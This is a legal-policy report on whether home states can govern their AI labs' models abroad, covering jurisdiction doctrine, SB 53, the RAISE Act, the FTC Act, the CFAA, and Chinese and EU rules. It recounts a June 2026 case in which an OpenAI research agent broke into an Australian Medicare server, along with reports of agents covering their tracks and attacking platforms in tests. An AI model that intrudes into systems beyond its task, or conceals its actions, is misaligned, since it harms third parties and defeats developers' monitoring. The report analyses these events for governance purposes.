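# Can a country govern what its AI companies' models do abroad?

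## Who has the power to regulate an AI model built in one country and used in another?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The companies that build the most capable models are based in a few countries, above all the United States and China, but people in most of the world use their models. Regulating these companies raises an old legal problem in a new form, because a company, its computers, its customers and the people its product harms may all be in different countries. Two events in 2026 illustrated the problem. In June the US government cut off foreign access to two AI models, and an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into an Australian government site.

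Lawyers call a country a "state". A company's home state is the country where it is legally registered or has its headquarters. A host state is any other country where people use the company's model or feel the model's effects. A frontier lab is a company that develops models at or near the highest level of capability. Deployment means making a model available for use, and downstream use is what customers and other third parties then do with it.

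### How a model reaches users abroad

How much a lab can do about a user in another country depends on how the model reaches that user. The most direct route is the lab's own app or its programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Either way, the model stays on computers that the lab owns or rents, and only the requests and answers cross the border. The lab can monitor that traffic, within the limits of privacy law and its promises to customers. It can also replace the model overnight, close a single account or block a whole country. But if a Brazilian bank builds a chatbot on the programming interface, the lab knows the bank but may know nothing about the person typing. Users can also disguise their location.

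Many foreign customers buy access to a model from a cloud reseller instead of from the lab that built it. A cloud reseller is a company that rents out computing power and also offers several labs' models. The reseller holds the customer's account and often runs the model in its own data centres. The lab's contract with the reseller determines which customer requests the lab can see, and it may see none. The lab can supply a new version or withdraw the model from sale, but it may need the reseller's help to cut off one customer.

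Software companies add another layer when they build another company's model into their own product. In February 2026, Ginny Badanes of Microsoft gave evidence to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for its inquiry *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). After a member pointed out that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, runs on other companies' models, Badanes replied that Microsoft has more control over its own, smaller models and checks the others at deployment, not in training. She said that, in general, "responsibility follows meaningful control". The principle is sensible, but it also suits a company that can assign responsibility to the model's developer.

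A foreign subsidiary changes an AI lab's legal position more than its technical one. The lab sets up a company in a country such as Ireland or Japan to sign contracts and employ staff, but the model may still run on the parent's computers, where the parent can see and change as much as before. The subsidiary is a separate legal person, so a court will not automatically treat its acts as the parent's. The host state can also inspect the subsidiary's offices and seize its money.

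Contracts with foreign governments vary most. A ministry may use the lab's ordinary API or insist on running a copy of the model inside its own closed network. In the second case, the lab may be unable to see how the model is used, and it can update or remove the model only with the ministry's cooperation. The lab then has to rely on any contract terms covering permitted uses and the right to end the service.

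A lab that releases an open-weight model gives up all technical control over it. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on suitable hardware or retrain it. The lab cannot monitor or recall those copies. It can publish a better version, which users may ignore, and it can sue over any licence breaches it discovers. Rob Sherman of Meta, who gave evidence alongside Badanes, presented openness as a safeguard and called such models a "glass box" that anybody can examine. But Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, point out that the harms of open models are harder to trace to the provider, the company that frontier regulation would normally address.

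### Making rules, judging and enforcing

International law distinguishes between a state's power to make rules through its parliament or regulators (prescriptive jurisdiction), to hear cases in its courts (adjudicatory jurisdiction), and to have its officials arrest someone, search an office, seize money or shut down a service (enforcement jurisdiction). A state may have one of these powers over an event but not another.

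The power to make rules reaches furthest. Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, sets out the conventional view, as an influential American restatement of the law puts it: a state may regulate events abroad if it has a "genuine connection" to them. Three sorts of connection matter most for AI:

- Territory: the state may regulate people, property and conduct inside its borders.
- Nationality: it may regulate what its own nationals, including its companies, do elsewhere.
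- Effects: it may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside its borders.

Criddle also lists less common grounds, such as harm to a state's nationals abroad, threats to its security, and crimes of universal concern like genocide and torture.

If a lab in California serves users in Kenya, both the United States and Kenya can claim the power to regulate its model. The United States can rely on the lab's nationality, and also on territory if the lab trains or runs the model there. Kenya can rely on territory, because the users are there, and on the model's effects in the country. International law has few rules for choosing between such claims, so both states may regulate the same model at once. Caputo and colleagues relied on effects when they proposed that a British AI law should cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects"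 on the United Kingdom.

The classic authority on whether a country can apply its laws to conduct outside its territory is a shipping case. On 2 August 1926, the French steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law allowed it, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it.

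The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The Court ruled for Turkey in 1927, holding that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to events abroad, unless a specific rule forbids it. It found no such rule here. The offence had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory. The judges split six to six, and the President's casting vote decided the case. The split overstates the disagreement, because Moore, in *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*, objected only to the link with a Turkish statute that punished foreigners for offences abroad against Turkish subjects.

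The Court took the opposite starting point on enforcement. A state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it. Turkey could try Demons because the Lotus had docked in Constantinople. If the ship had turned back to France, Turkey would have had no defendant, even though its law and its grievance would have been the same. The Turkish statute itself allowed punishment only if the offender was arrested in Turkey.

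The same limit applies to AI, but the home state has an advantage. Without Kenya's consent, American officials may not raid a data centre in Nairobi, question witnesses there, or seize a copy of a model that a customer there has downloaded. But if an American lab runs the model itself, the people who can change it or switch it off are mostly in the United States. An order to the lab's office in San Francisco then takes effect in Nairobi within minutes, without any official crossing a border. Kenya can try to block the service at its border, but it has no comparable power over the lab unless the lab keeps staff or money in Kenya.

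Criddle thinks the conventional view gives powerful states too much latitude. He argues that the right of peoples to self-determination also limits a state's power to make rules, because a people should live only under laws it has freely accepted. He makes an exception for laws that apply shared norms, such as those in human rights treaties. His objection is weaker when a home state regulates its own company than when it regulates foreigners directly, but it still has some force. If the US government decides what a model may tell its users about medicine or politics, Kenyans live with a decision they had no vote in.

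### When US statutes stop at the border

A country can have the power to make a rule that applies abroad without having used it. Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, US courts read a statute as applying only at home unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. The modern version of the presumption comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010). The bank's ordinary shares traded on exchanges in Australia and other countries, but not in the United States. In 1998 it bought HomeSide, a mortgage-servicing company in Florida. In 2001 it wrote down HomeSide's value by a total of $2.2 billion, and the bank's share price slumped. Australian shareholders sued in New York, alleging that HomeSide's managers had manipulated its financial models to inflate its value.

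The shareholders lost, even though much of the alleged deception had happened in Florida. "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none," Justice Scalia wrote for the Court. The conduct in Florida was not enough, because the "focus" of the securities statute was on the purchase and sale of shares in the United States, not on where a fraud began. Australia, France and the United Kingdom had all filed briefs supporting the bank, which shows that foreign governments do not always welcome American law, even when it would help their own citizens.

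The Court was clear that the presumption is a way of reading statutes and does not limit what Congress may do. According to a commentary on the ruling, *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd*, Congress soon passed a law that let the government and the securities regulator, but not private investors, sue over foreign transactions.

In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community*, the US Supreme Court (2016) turned this reasoning into a two-step test. A court first asks whether the statute clearly indicates that it applies abroad. If it does, it applies within the limits Congress wrote into it. If it does not, the court identifies the statute's focus and asks where the conduct relevant to that focus took place. The case counts as domestic if that conduct took place in the United States, even if other events happened abroad, but the claim fails if the relevant conduct took place in another country, regardless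 of what else happened in the United States.

The case shows that a statute can reach further abroad for prosecutors than for private plaintiffs. The European Community had accused RJR Nabisco, a tobacco company, of a scheme to launder drug money through cigarette sales, and sued under RICO, a US law against organised crime. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) recounts that the justices agreed that RICO's criminal provisions apply abroad as far as the laws against the underlying crimes do, and that the money laundering law covers US nationals abroad. But they split four to three on private lawsuits, and the majority allowed those only for injuries suffered in the United States.

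The Supreme Court put still more weight on the place of conduct in *Abitron* (2023), a trademark case. Foreign companies had put allegedly infringing marks on goods abroad, and some of the goods ended up in the United States. Five justices held that US trademark law applied only if infringing conduct took place in the United States, even if American buyers were confused. The Transnational Litigation Blog criticises the ruling because it can exclude cases in which Congress cared about harmful effects in the United States.

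If Congress required AI labs to test models for dangerous abilities before release, the law's focus would probably be the lab's own conduct. If that conduct took place in California, a court could treat the case as domestic even if every user were abroad. But if a law let injured users sue, courts might well limit it to injuries suffered in the United States, as with RICO's private claims, unless Congress explicitly covered foreign injuries.

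### What a home state may do and what it must do

A home state therefore has ample room to regulate its labs' conduct abroad. Whether it must is more contested. The usual starting point is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles, but they create no new legal obligations. Under Principle 2, states should make clear that they expect companies based in their territory to respect human rights in all their operations. According to the official commentary, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate those companies' activities abroad, or prohibit them from doing so if they have a recognised ground of jurisdiction.

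The commentary also distinguishes two ways a state can govern conduct abroad. It can adopt a domestic measure with consequences abroad, such as requiring parent companies to report on their worldwide operations, or it can legislate directly for conduct abroad, as it does with criminal laws that apply to its nationals wherever they go.

Six years later, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights went further in its *General Comment No. 24* (2017), which interprets the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty that covers matters such as health, work and education. The Committee reads the treaty as requiring states that have joined it to take the necessary steps to prevent violations abroad by companies based in their territory, without infringing the host state's sovereignty. It reasons that the treaty's obligations have no general territorial limit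 and that the treaty calls for international cooperation. On this view, a state should not stand by while a company under its control does foreseeable harm in another country.

The Committee does not hold a state responsible for everything its companies do, but a state breaches the treaty if it failed to take reasonable measures that could have prevented the harm. Not having foreseen the harm is no defense if it was reasonably foreseeable. The state should also require companies to look for and prevent abuses by their subsidiaries and business partners, wherever those are. The Committee maintains that this last duty is not extraterritorial jurisdiction, since the state is giving orders to a company at home. It is the closest thing in these texts to a legal duty to supervise a lab's foreign deployments, but it does not bind the United States, which signed the Covenant in 1977 but, unlike China,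 never ratified it.

The International Court of Justice addressed states' duty to regulate private companies in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. According to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, by the law firm Hausfeld, a private company's conduct does not count as the state's own, but the state may be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence in regulating that company. Such a failure can include leaving the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction unchecked. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but Slaughter and May, in *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, expect this one to be especially influential because the fifteen judges were unanimous.

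It is unclear how far this applies to AI. The Court relied partly on climate treaties, and AI has no comparable body of law. An argument for a similar duty would have to rely more on the older customary rule, which the Committee also cites, that a state must not allow its territory to be used to cause damage in another state. An attack by a model running on servers in the home state would fit that rule fairly well, but bad medical advice to a user abroad would fit much less easily.

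### Four levers for a home state

A government can try to influence what its labs' models do abroad by setting rules on how labs build them, deciding who may have access to them, requiring labs to check their customers, or making labs pay after harm occurs. Some of these measures depend much more than others on what the lab can see and control.

Rules on how a model is built affect the model wherever it is used. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a lab has good reason to sell the same model everywhere. Sherman told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Meta was "not building a separate AI model" for each of the United Kingdom, France and the United States. If a home state requires a lab to train its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, users in other countries get the same refusals without their governments having to pass a law. Caputo and colleagues argue more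 generally that a well-designed domestic law can shape activity abroad without necessarily raising hard questions of extraterritoriality.

This works only for features that are part of the model itself. In Sherman's example from data protection, Meta built tools to let people see the information it held about them, partly because British law required it, and then offered the tools worldwide. It did not extend the European Union's separate disclosure formalities to people in Britain. Filters, account settings and privacy notices can differ by country even when the underlying model is the same. A law that covers only models on sale at home would also leave a lab free to offer a less restricted version abroad, if it thought the extra work worthwhile. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also try to train the safeguards out of it.

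Rules on access depend on the lab's ability to refuse service, which the US government relied on in June 2026. They are strongest when the lab runs the model itself and knows who its customers are, but they can't stop people from using weights they have already downloaded. Duties to check customers require more information, because the lab must know what the model is being used for as well as who is using it. A reseller or a ministry's closed network may hide both.

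Under liability law, a lab chooses its own precautions and a court decides afterwards whether they were good enough. The home state's courts have an advantage because they can reach the company and much of its money. But it is difficult to decide which company in the chain should pay. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked who should be responsible if a model gives bad legal advice or manipulates a vulnerable person, Badanes said it would depend on where the mistake had occurred. Sherman declined to say what the right legal framework would be, but expected that courts would usually have to divide the blame among several parties.

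## What do the labs' home countries require of them abroad today?

The AI laws of the United States, China and the European Union mostly protect people at home. American law reaches furthest abroad. California and New York have passed laws on frontier labs that do not require the harm to happen in a particular place, and two older federal laws, on consumer protection and hacking, cover some harm in other countries. But none of these laws gives a lab a general duty to protect its foreign users.

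### California's and New York's laws on frontier labs

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither definition requires the lab to be Californian or its users to be American.

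A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents.

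SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a lab's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
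- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. If the US military lawfully used a model in an operation overseas, the law would therefore not cover any resulting deaths.

Read literally, the definition covers a chemical attack in Jakarta as well as one in Los Angeles, because it doesn't specify where the 50 people must be. A lab could object that California's courts presume state statutes apply only within the state, as the California Supreme Court did in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), a case about overtime pay. But SB 53 regulates what a lab writes, publishes and reports, and several of the largest labs do those things in California. Harm abroad matters only because it helps define the risks a lab must plan for and the incidents it must report.

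A lab has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

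If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute does not require that authority to be American, so a foreign police force might qualify. Reports of other incidents go only to California. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the statute does not list foreign governments as recipients.

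New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are almost identical to California's (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), but other rules differ.

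| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Bodies that may receive the report from the state | State legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | "Other governmental entities" |
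| Maximum penalty for each violation | $1 million | $1 million, rising to $3 million after the first |

New York's territorial limit depends on where the model is, not where the harm occurs. Once a lab offers a model to New Yorkers, the act covers that model even if it causes harm in another country. But the act might not cover a model that a lab builds and uses only in its California offices. New York's officials also have more freedom to warn a foreign government, because the act does not limit "governmental entities" to American ones.

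The penalties are small, since a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, and New York's act explicitly gives private individuals no right to sue. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to find violations. SB 53 does protect employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. Even so, California will probably find harm abroad harder to detect, because foreign officials and journalists, who have no role in enforcing the law, are likely to notice it first.

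### Two older federal laws that reach abroad

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a broader power over how American companies treat foreigners. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. Section 5(a)(4), which Congress added in 2006, applies this prohibition to practices involving foreign commerce if they cause, or are likely to cause, reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, or if they involve "material conduct occurring within the United States". Under the second condition, no American has to be injured. The FTC can use all its usual remedies, including restitution to foreign victims.

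Suppose a lab in San Francisco promises users in Brazil that it will not train its models on their conversations, then trains on them anyway. If its managers planned the deception in San Francisco, the FTC could bring a case even if every victim was Brazilian. The presumption against extraterritoriality would do little to protect the lab, because Congress has clearly indicated that the FTC Act applies to foreign commerce.

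The FTC Act has other limits. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. This test suits a broken privacy promise better than a foreign ministry's use of a model to track dissidents. Recovering money for consumers has also been harder since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ended the agency's quickest way of doing so. Congress renewed the FTC's power over foreign commerce in 2020, but only until 30 September 2027.

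The FTC has begun to use its general powers against frontier labs. In October, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The investigation had begun that summer, and the FTC reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands. A subpoena only compels a company to hand over evidence, so these demands do not mean that either lab broke the law. If the FTC brings a case, section 5(a)(4) would allow it to include harm to foreign users, but would not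 require it to.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, has also covered computers outside the United States since 2001, if their use affects US commerce or communication. An American who breaks into a server in Sydney can therefore commit a crime under US law. But the offence of obtaining information from a computer requires a person to have intentionally accessed it without authorisation or exceeded the access they were given. Carelessness is not enough, so the law is hard to apply to a lab whose agent does something nobody at the lab intended.

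Victims can also sue under the act, and its definition of a victim can include foreign governments. They must show certain kinds of harm, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Investigating a break-in could easily cost more than that. They must also prove a violation of the act, so the problem of intent applies here too. The act also bars lawsuits over the negligent design of software, and a lab would probably rely on that rule if a victim argued that the lab had trained an agent badly.

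### How China and the European Union limit their AI laws

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in effect since August 2023, require providers to avoid prohibited content, uphold "core socialist values" and use training data from lawful sources. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. But Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese lab that offered a chatbot only in Indonesia would have no duties under these measures.

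Chinese rules can still affect foreign users if a lab sells the same model at home and abroad. In early 2025, for example, the chatbot of the Chinese lab DeepSeek refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre even with users outside China. An American safety rule would reach users in Kenya through the same mechanism that spread this censorship.

China also bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence to export others. Since 2020 its catalogue of these technologies has included some AI technologies, such as personalised recommendations based on data analysis. The catalogue lets Beijing stop a transfer of technology to a foreign buyer, but it does not create a duty towards the people who use a Chinese model after the government has allowed the transfer.

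The EU's AI Act is a domestic law for a French lab such as Mistral, but the lab's duties under it depend mainly on whether it offers its models in the EU. Under Article 2, the act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. A French lab that offered a model only in Morocco would therefore have no duties under the act as the model's provider. Mistral sells its models in the EU, so it must comply.

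The act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the EU market, but the definition of a "serious incident" includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, with no stated limit on where it happens. Mistral would arguably have to report a death in Senegal if a model it also sold in Europe had caused it.

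The EU's bans on certain uses of AI, such as some forms of social scoring, have a clearer gap. They prohibit companies from selling, supplying or using the banned systems, but the act counts only sales and supply in the EU. A European company could therefore sell a foreign government a system that it could not lawfully sell at home, unless another law, such as the EU's export rules on surveillance technology, prevented it. The act also covers organisations based in the EU that use AI systems themselves, and does not explicitly require the use to take place there. A French company that used a banned system in its operations abroad could therefore be in a worse legal position than one that sold the system to a foreign buyer.

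### The Medicare breach of June 2026

Australia's experience in 2026 shows that these rules may do little for a host state. Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, is run by a government agency called Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline of the breach, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November.

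OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. It got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

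OpenAI later said the agent had found a way to make the website's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

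OpenAI took almost two months to notice the breach, which its security team had recorded by 12 August after reviewing billions of past agent runs. According to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), OpenAI began looking for such behaviour after its agents attacked several platforms during tests in July. After recording the breach, it waited another four weeks before telling Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message that day.

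Services Australia was slow as well. Its staff checked the inbox once a day and found OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. In Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), the Associated Press reported that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In the Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), Reuters reported at least four breaches of Australian government websites. The premier of New South Wales said that an OpenAI bot had also accessed a research database at the state's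 crime statistics bureau.

### Did US law require OpenAI to do anything?

SB 53, which was in force at the time, was the most relevant home-state law. It covers risks from a lab's internal use of its models as well as from models it has released. If the breach was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had to report it to California within 15 days of discovering it, so by 27 August at the latest. That deadline was two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

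Based on the public facts, however, the breach probably did not qualify. SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but this one fell far short of killing or seriously injuring 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the loss of control did not injure anyone.

The last rule that might apply covers models that deceive their developers. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) links to a headline describing OpenAI agents covering their tracks after hacking government websites. If the agent in the Medicare case did this to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, California would have a stronger argument that OpenAI had to report the incident. California would still have to show that the behaviour revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report to California, and SB 53 would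 not have required anyone to pass the report on to Australia.

A case based on OpenAI's safety framework may be more promising. SB 53 requires large developers to cover the risks of internal use in their frameworks and to follow them. If OpenAI had promised controls on internal agents and not applied them, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation, wherever the agent did damage. The state would have to prove that OpenAI broke a specific promise, and a carefully worded framework may contain few of those.

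New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its 72-hour reporting deadline would have been much more useful than California's 15 days, but the act uses the same definition of an incident, so OpenAI could have made the same argument that the breach was too small to report.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits what the agent did better. The Medicare server was probably a "protected computer", because people in the United States could use it through a public website. But prosecutors would have to prove that a person, or OpenAI itself, intended the unauthorised access. An instruction to research medical spending does not show that intent, and neither does the fact that OpenAI learned in August of a breach that happened in June.

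Australian law has a similar difficulty. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer who spoke to Information Age, pointed to the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to attribute these to the person or company that deployed it. Hattie thought this would be "very difficult" if the agent had acted in ways its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, still thought Australia should prosecute, and argued that OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach by disconnecting the agent from the internet. That is a strong argument that OpenAI was careless, but it does not prove intent.

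The FTC may have a more flexible power. Its subpoenas reportedly cover documents on safety incidents, a category broad enough to include the Medicare breach. The FTC would find it easier to build a case on what OpenAI told customers about its safeguards than on the breach itself, because the immediate victim was a government agency and no consumer seems to have lost anything. Neither the FTC Act nor any other US law discussed here required OpenAI to warn Australia.

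### What Washington and Canberra propose

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had published by early December 2026. All three, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None has passed, and they would not override stronger state laws.

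Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require government approval before a lab released an advanced model. Its effect abroad would depend heavily on whether it covered releases in other countries. Approval before release would have done little to prevent the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was using the agent internally.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closer to addressing that problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see how internal agents behave. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would avoid the difficulty of proving intent. Services Australia appears to be such a third party. But after *RJR Nabisco*, the bill would need to cover foreign injuries explicitly for Australians to be able to sue. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

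Australia has decided to write its own rules. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach and accepted all of them, but did not publish the review itself. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new AI safety regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke mandatory security rules, refused independent checks of their models, or failed to quickly tell the government about cybersecurity incidents.

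These duties would go further than California's in two ways that matter here. First, Australia would require independent evaluation, while SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. Second, Australia's reporting rule could cover much smaller incidents. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, which tracks such cases, quotes a recommendation that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", with no minimum number of deaths. Another recommendation is legal protection for labs that disclose incidents and near misses. This is sensible, because a lab that fears prosecution has a reason to hide a breach that only it has noticed.

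The government is also considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply if a model engaged in harmful conduct and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would have to examine the company's precautions instead of looking for an intention behind the agent's actions. Walsh's point about disconnecting the agent would be directly relevant under such a law.

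None of this is likely to lead to punishment for the June breach. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Albanese described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". When journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. As of 1 December, the government was still planning the AI safety law, which it intends to bring to parliament in 2027.

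Albanese said the new standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). That gives Australia some influence over OpenAI, a partner in a large planned data centre in Sydney. But the agent that broke into the Medicare website was doing research for OpenAI, not serving an Australian customer, and it reached the server over the internet. An agent from a lab with no customers, staff or investments in Australia could do the same, and Australia would then need the help of that lab's home state.

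## Can a company be held liable at home for helping a foreign government abuse people?

People harmed abroad can seek compensation in the courts of a company's home state without waiting for a regulator to act. For more than forty years, the best-known way to do this in the United States was the Alien Tort Statute (ATS), a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for certain breaches of international law. Lawyers used it first against individual torturers, then against oil companies, banks and food companies. The last major defendant was Cisco, a Californian maker of networking equipment accused of helping China build a surveillance system. In June 2026 the Supreme Court used that case to end almost all such claims.

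### From a torturer in Brooklyn to the oil companies

The Alien Tort Statute (ATS), which is one sentence long, lets federal courts hear "any civil action by an alien for a tort only" if the tort (a civil wrong such as assault) violates international law or a US treaty. Congress passed it after assaults on foreign diplomats embarrassed the new country. Hardly anyone used it for almost 200 years.

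That changed with *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980). In 1976 a Paraguayan police official, Américo Peña-Irala, tortured Joelito Filártiga, a political dissident's son, to death. The family later found Peña-Irala living in Brooklyn and sued him there, as the law professor Steve Vladeck recounts in *The Rise and Fall of the Alien Tort Statute*. The federal appeals court in New York held that torture by a state official violates international law and that the ATS allowed American courts to hear the claim. A judge then awarded the family more than $10 million. According to *Solving the Settlement Puzzle in Human Rights Litigation* (Aceves 2022), they never collected any of it.

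Companies were more attractive defendants because they had money and were easy to find. In 1996 villagers from Burma sued Unocal, a Californian oil company, over a gas pipeline in which it had invested. They alleged that soldiers guarding the route had forced them to work and had raped and killed people. In 2002 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Unocal could be liable if it had knowingly given practical help that had a substantial effect on the abuses. The court agreed to rehear the case with more judges, but the parties settled on confidential terms before it ruled, so the case left no binding decision on what counts as help.

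The families of Ken Saro-Wiwa and John Kpuinen, Nigerian activists executed by the military government in 1995, got a public settlement from Shell. They alleged that the company had collaborated with the regime to suppress opposition to its oil operations. Shell denied wrongdoing, and a judge initially dismissed the case, ruling that Britain was a better place to hear it. In June 2009, with a trial approaching, Shell companies agreed to pay $11 million. Another oil company paid $4.5 million, and the plaintiffs put $5 million of the total into a trust for the two men's people, the Ogoni.

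### How the Supreme Court narrowed the statute

The Supreme Court first interpreted the ATS in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). US drug agents had arranged for Mexicans to kidnap Humberto Álvarez-Machain, a doctor they suspected of helping to torture an American agent, and bring him to Texas. After his acquittal he sued one of the kidnappers, José Francisco Sosa, for arbitrary detention. The Court held that the ATS gives courts the power to hear cases but does not itself create a right to sue (a "cause of action").

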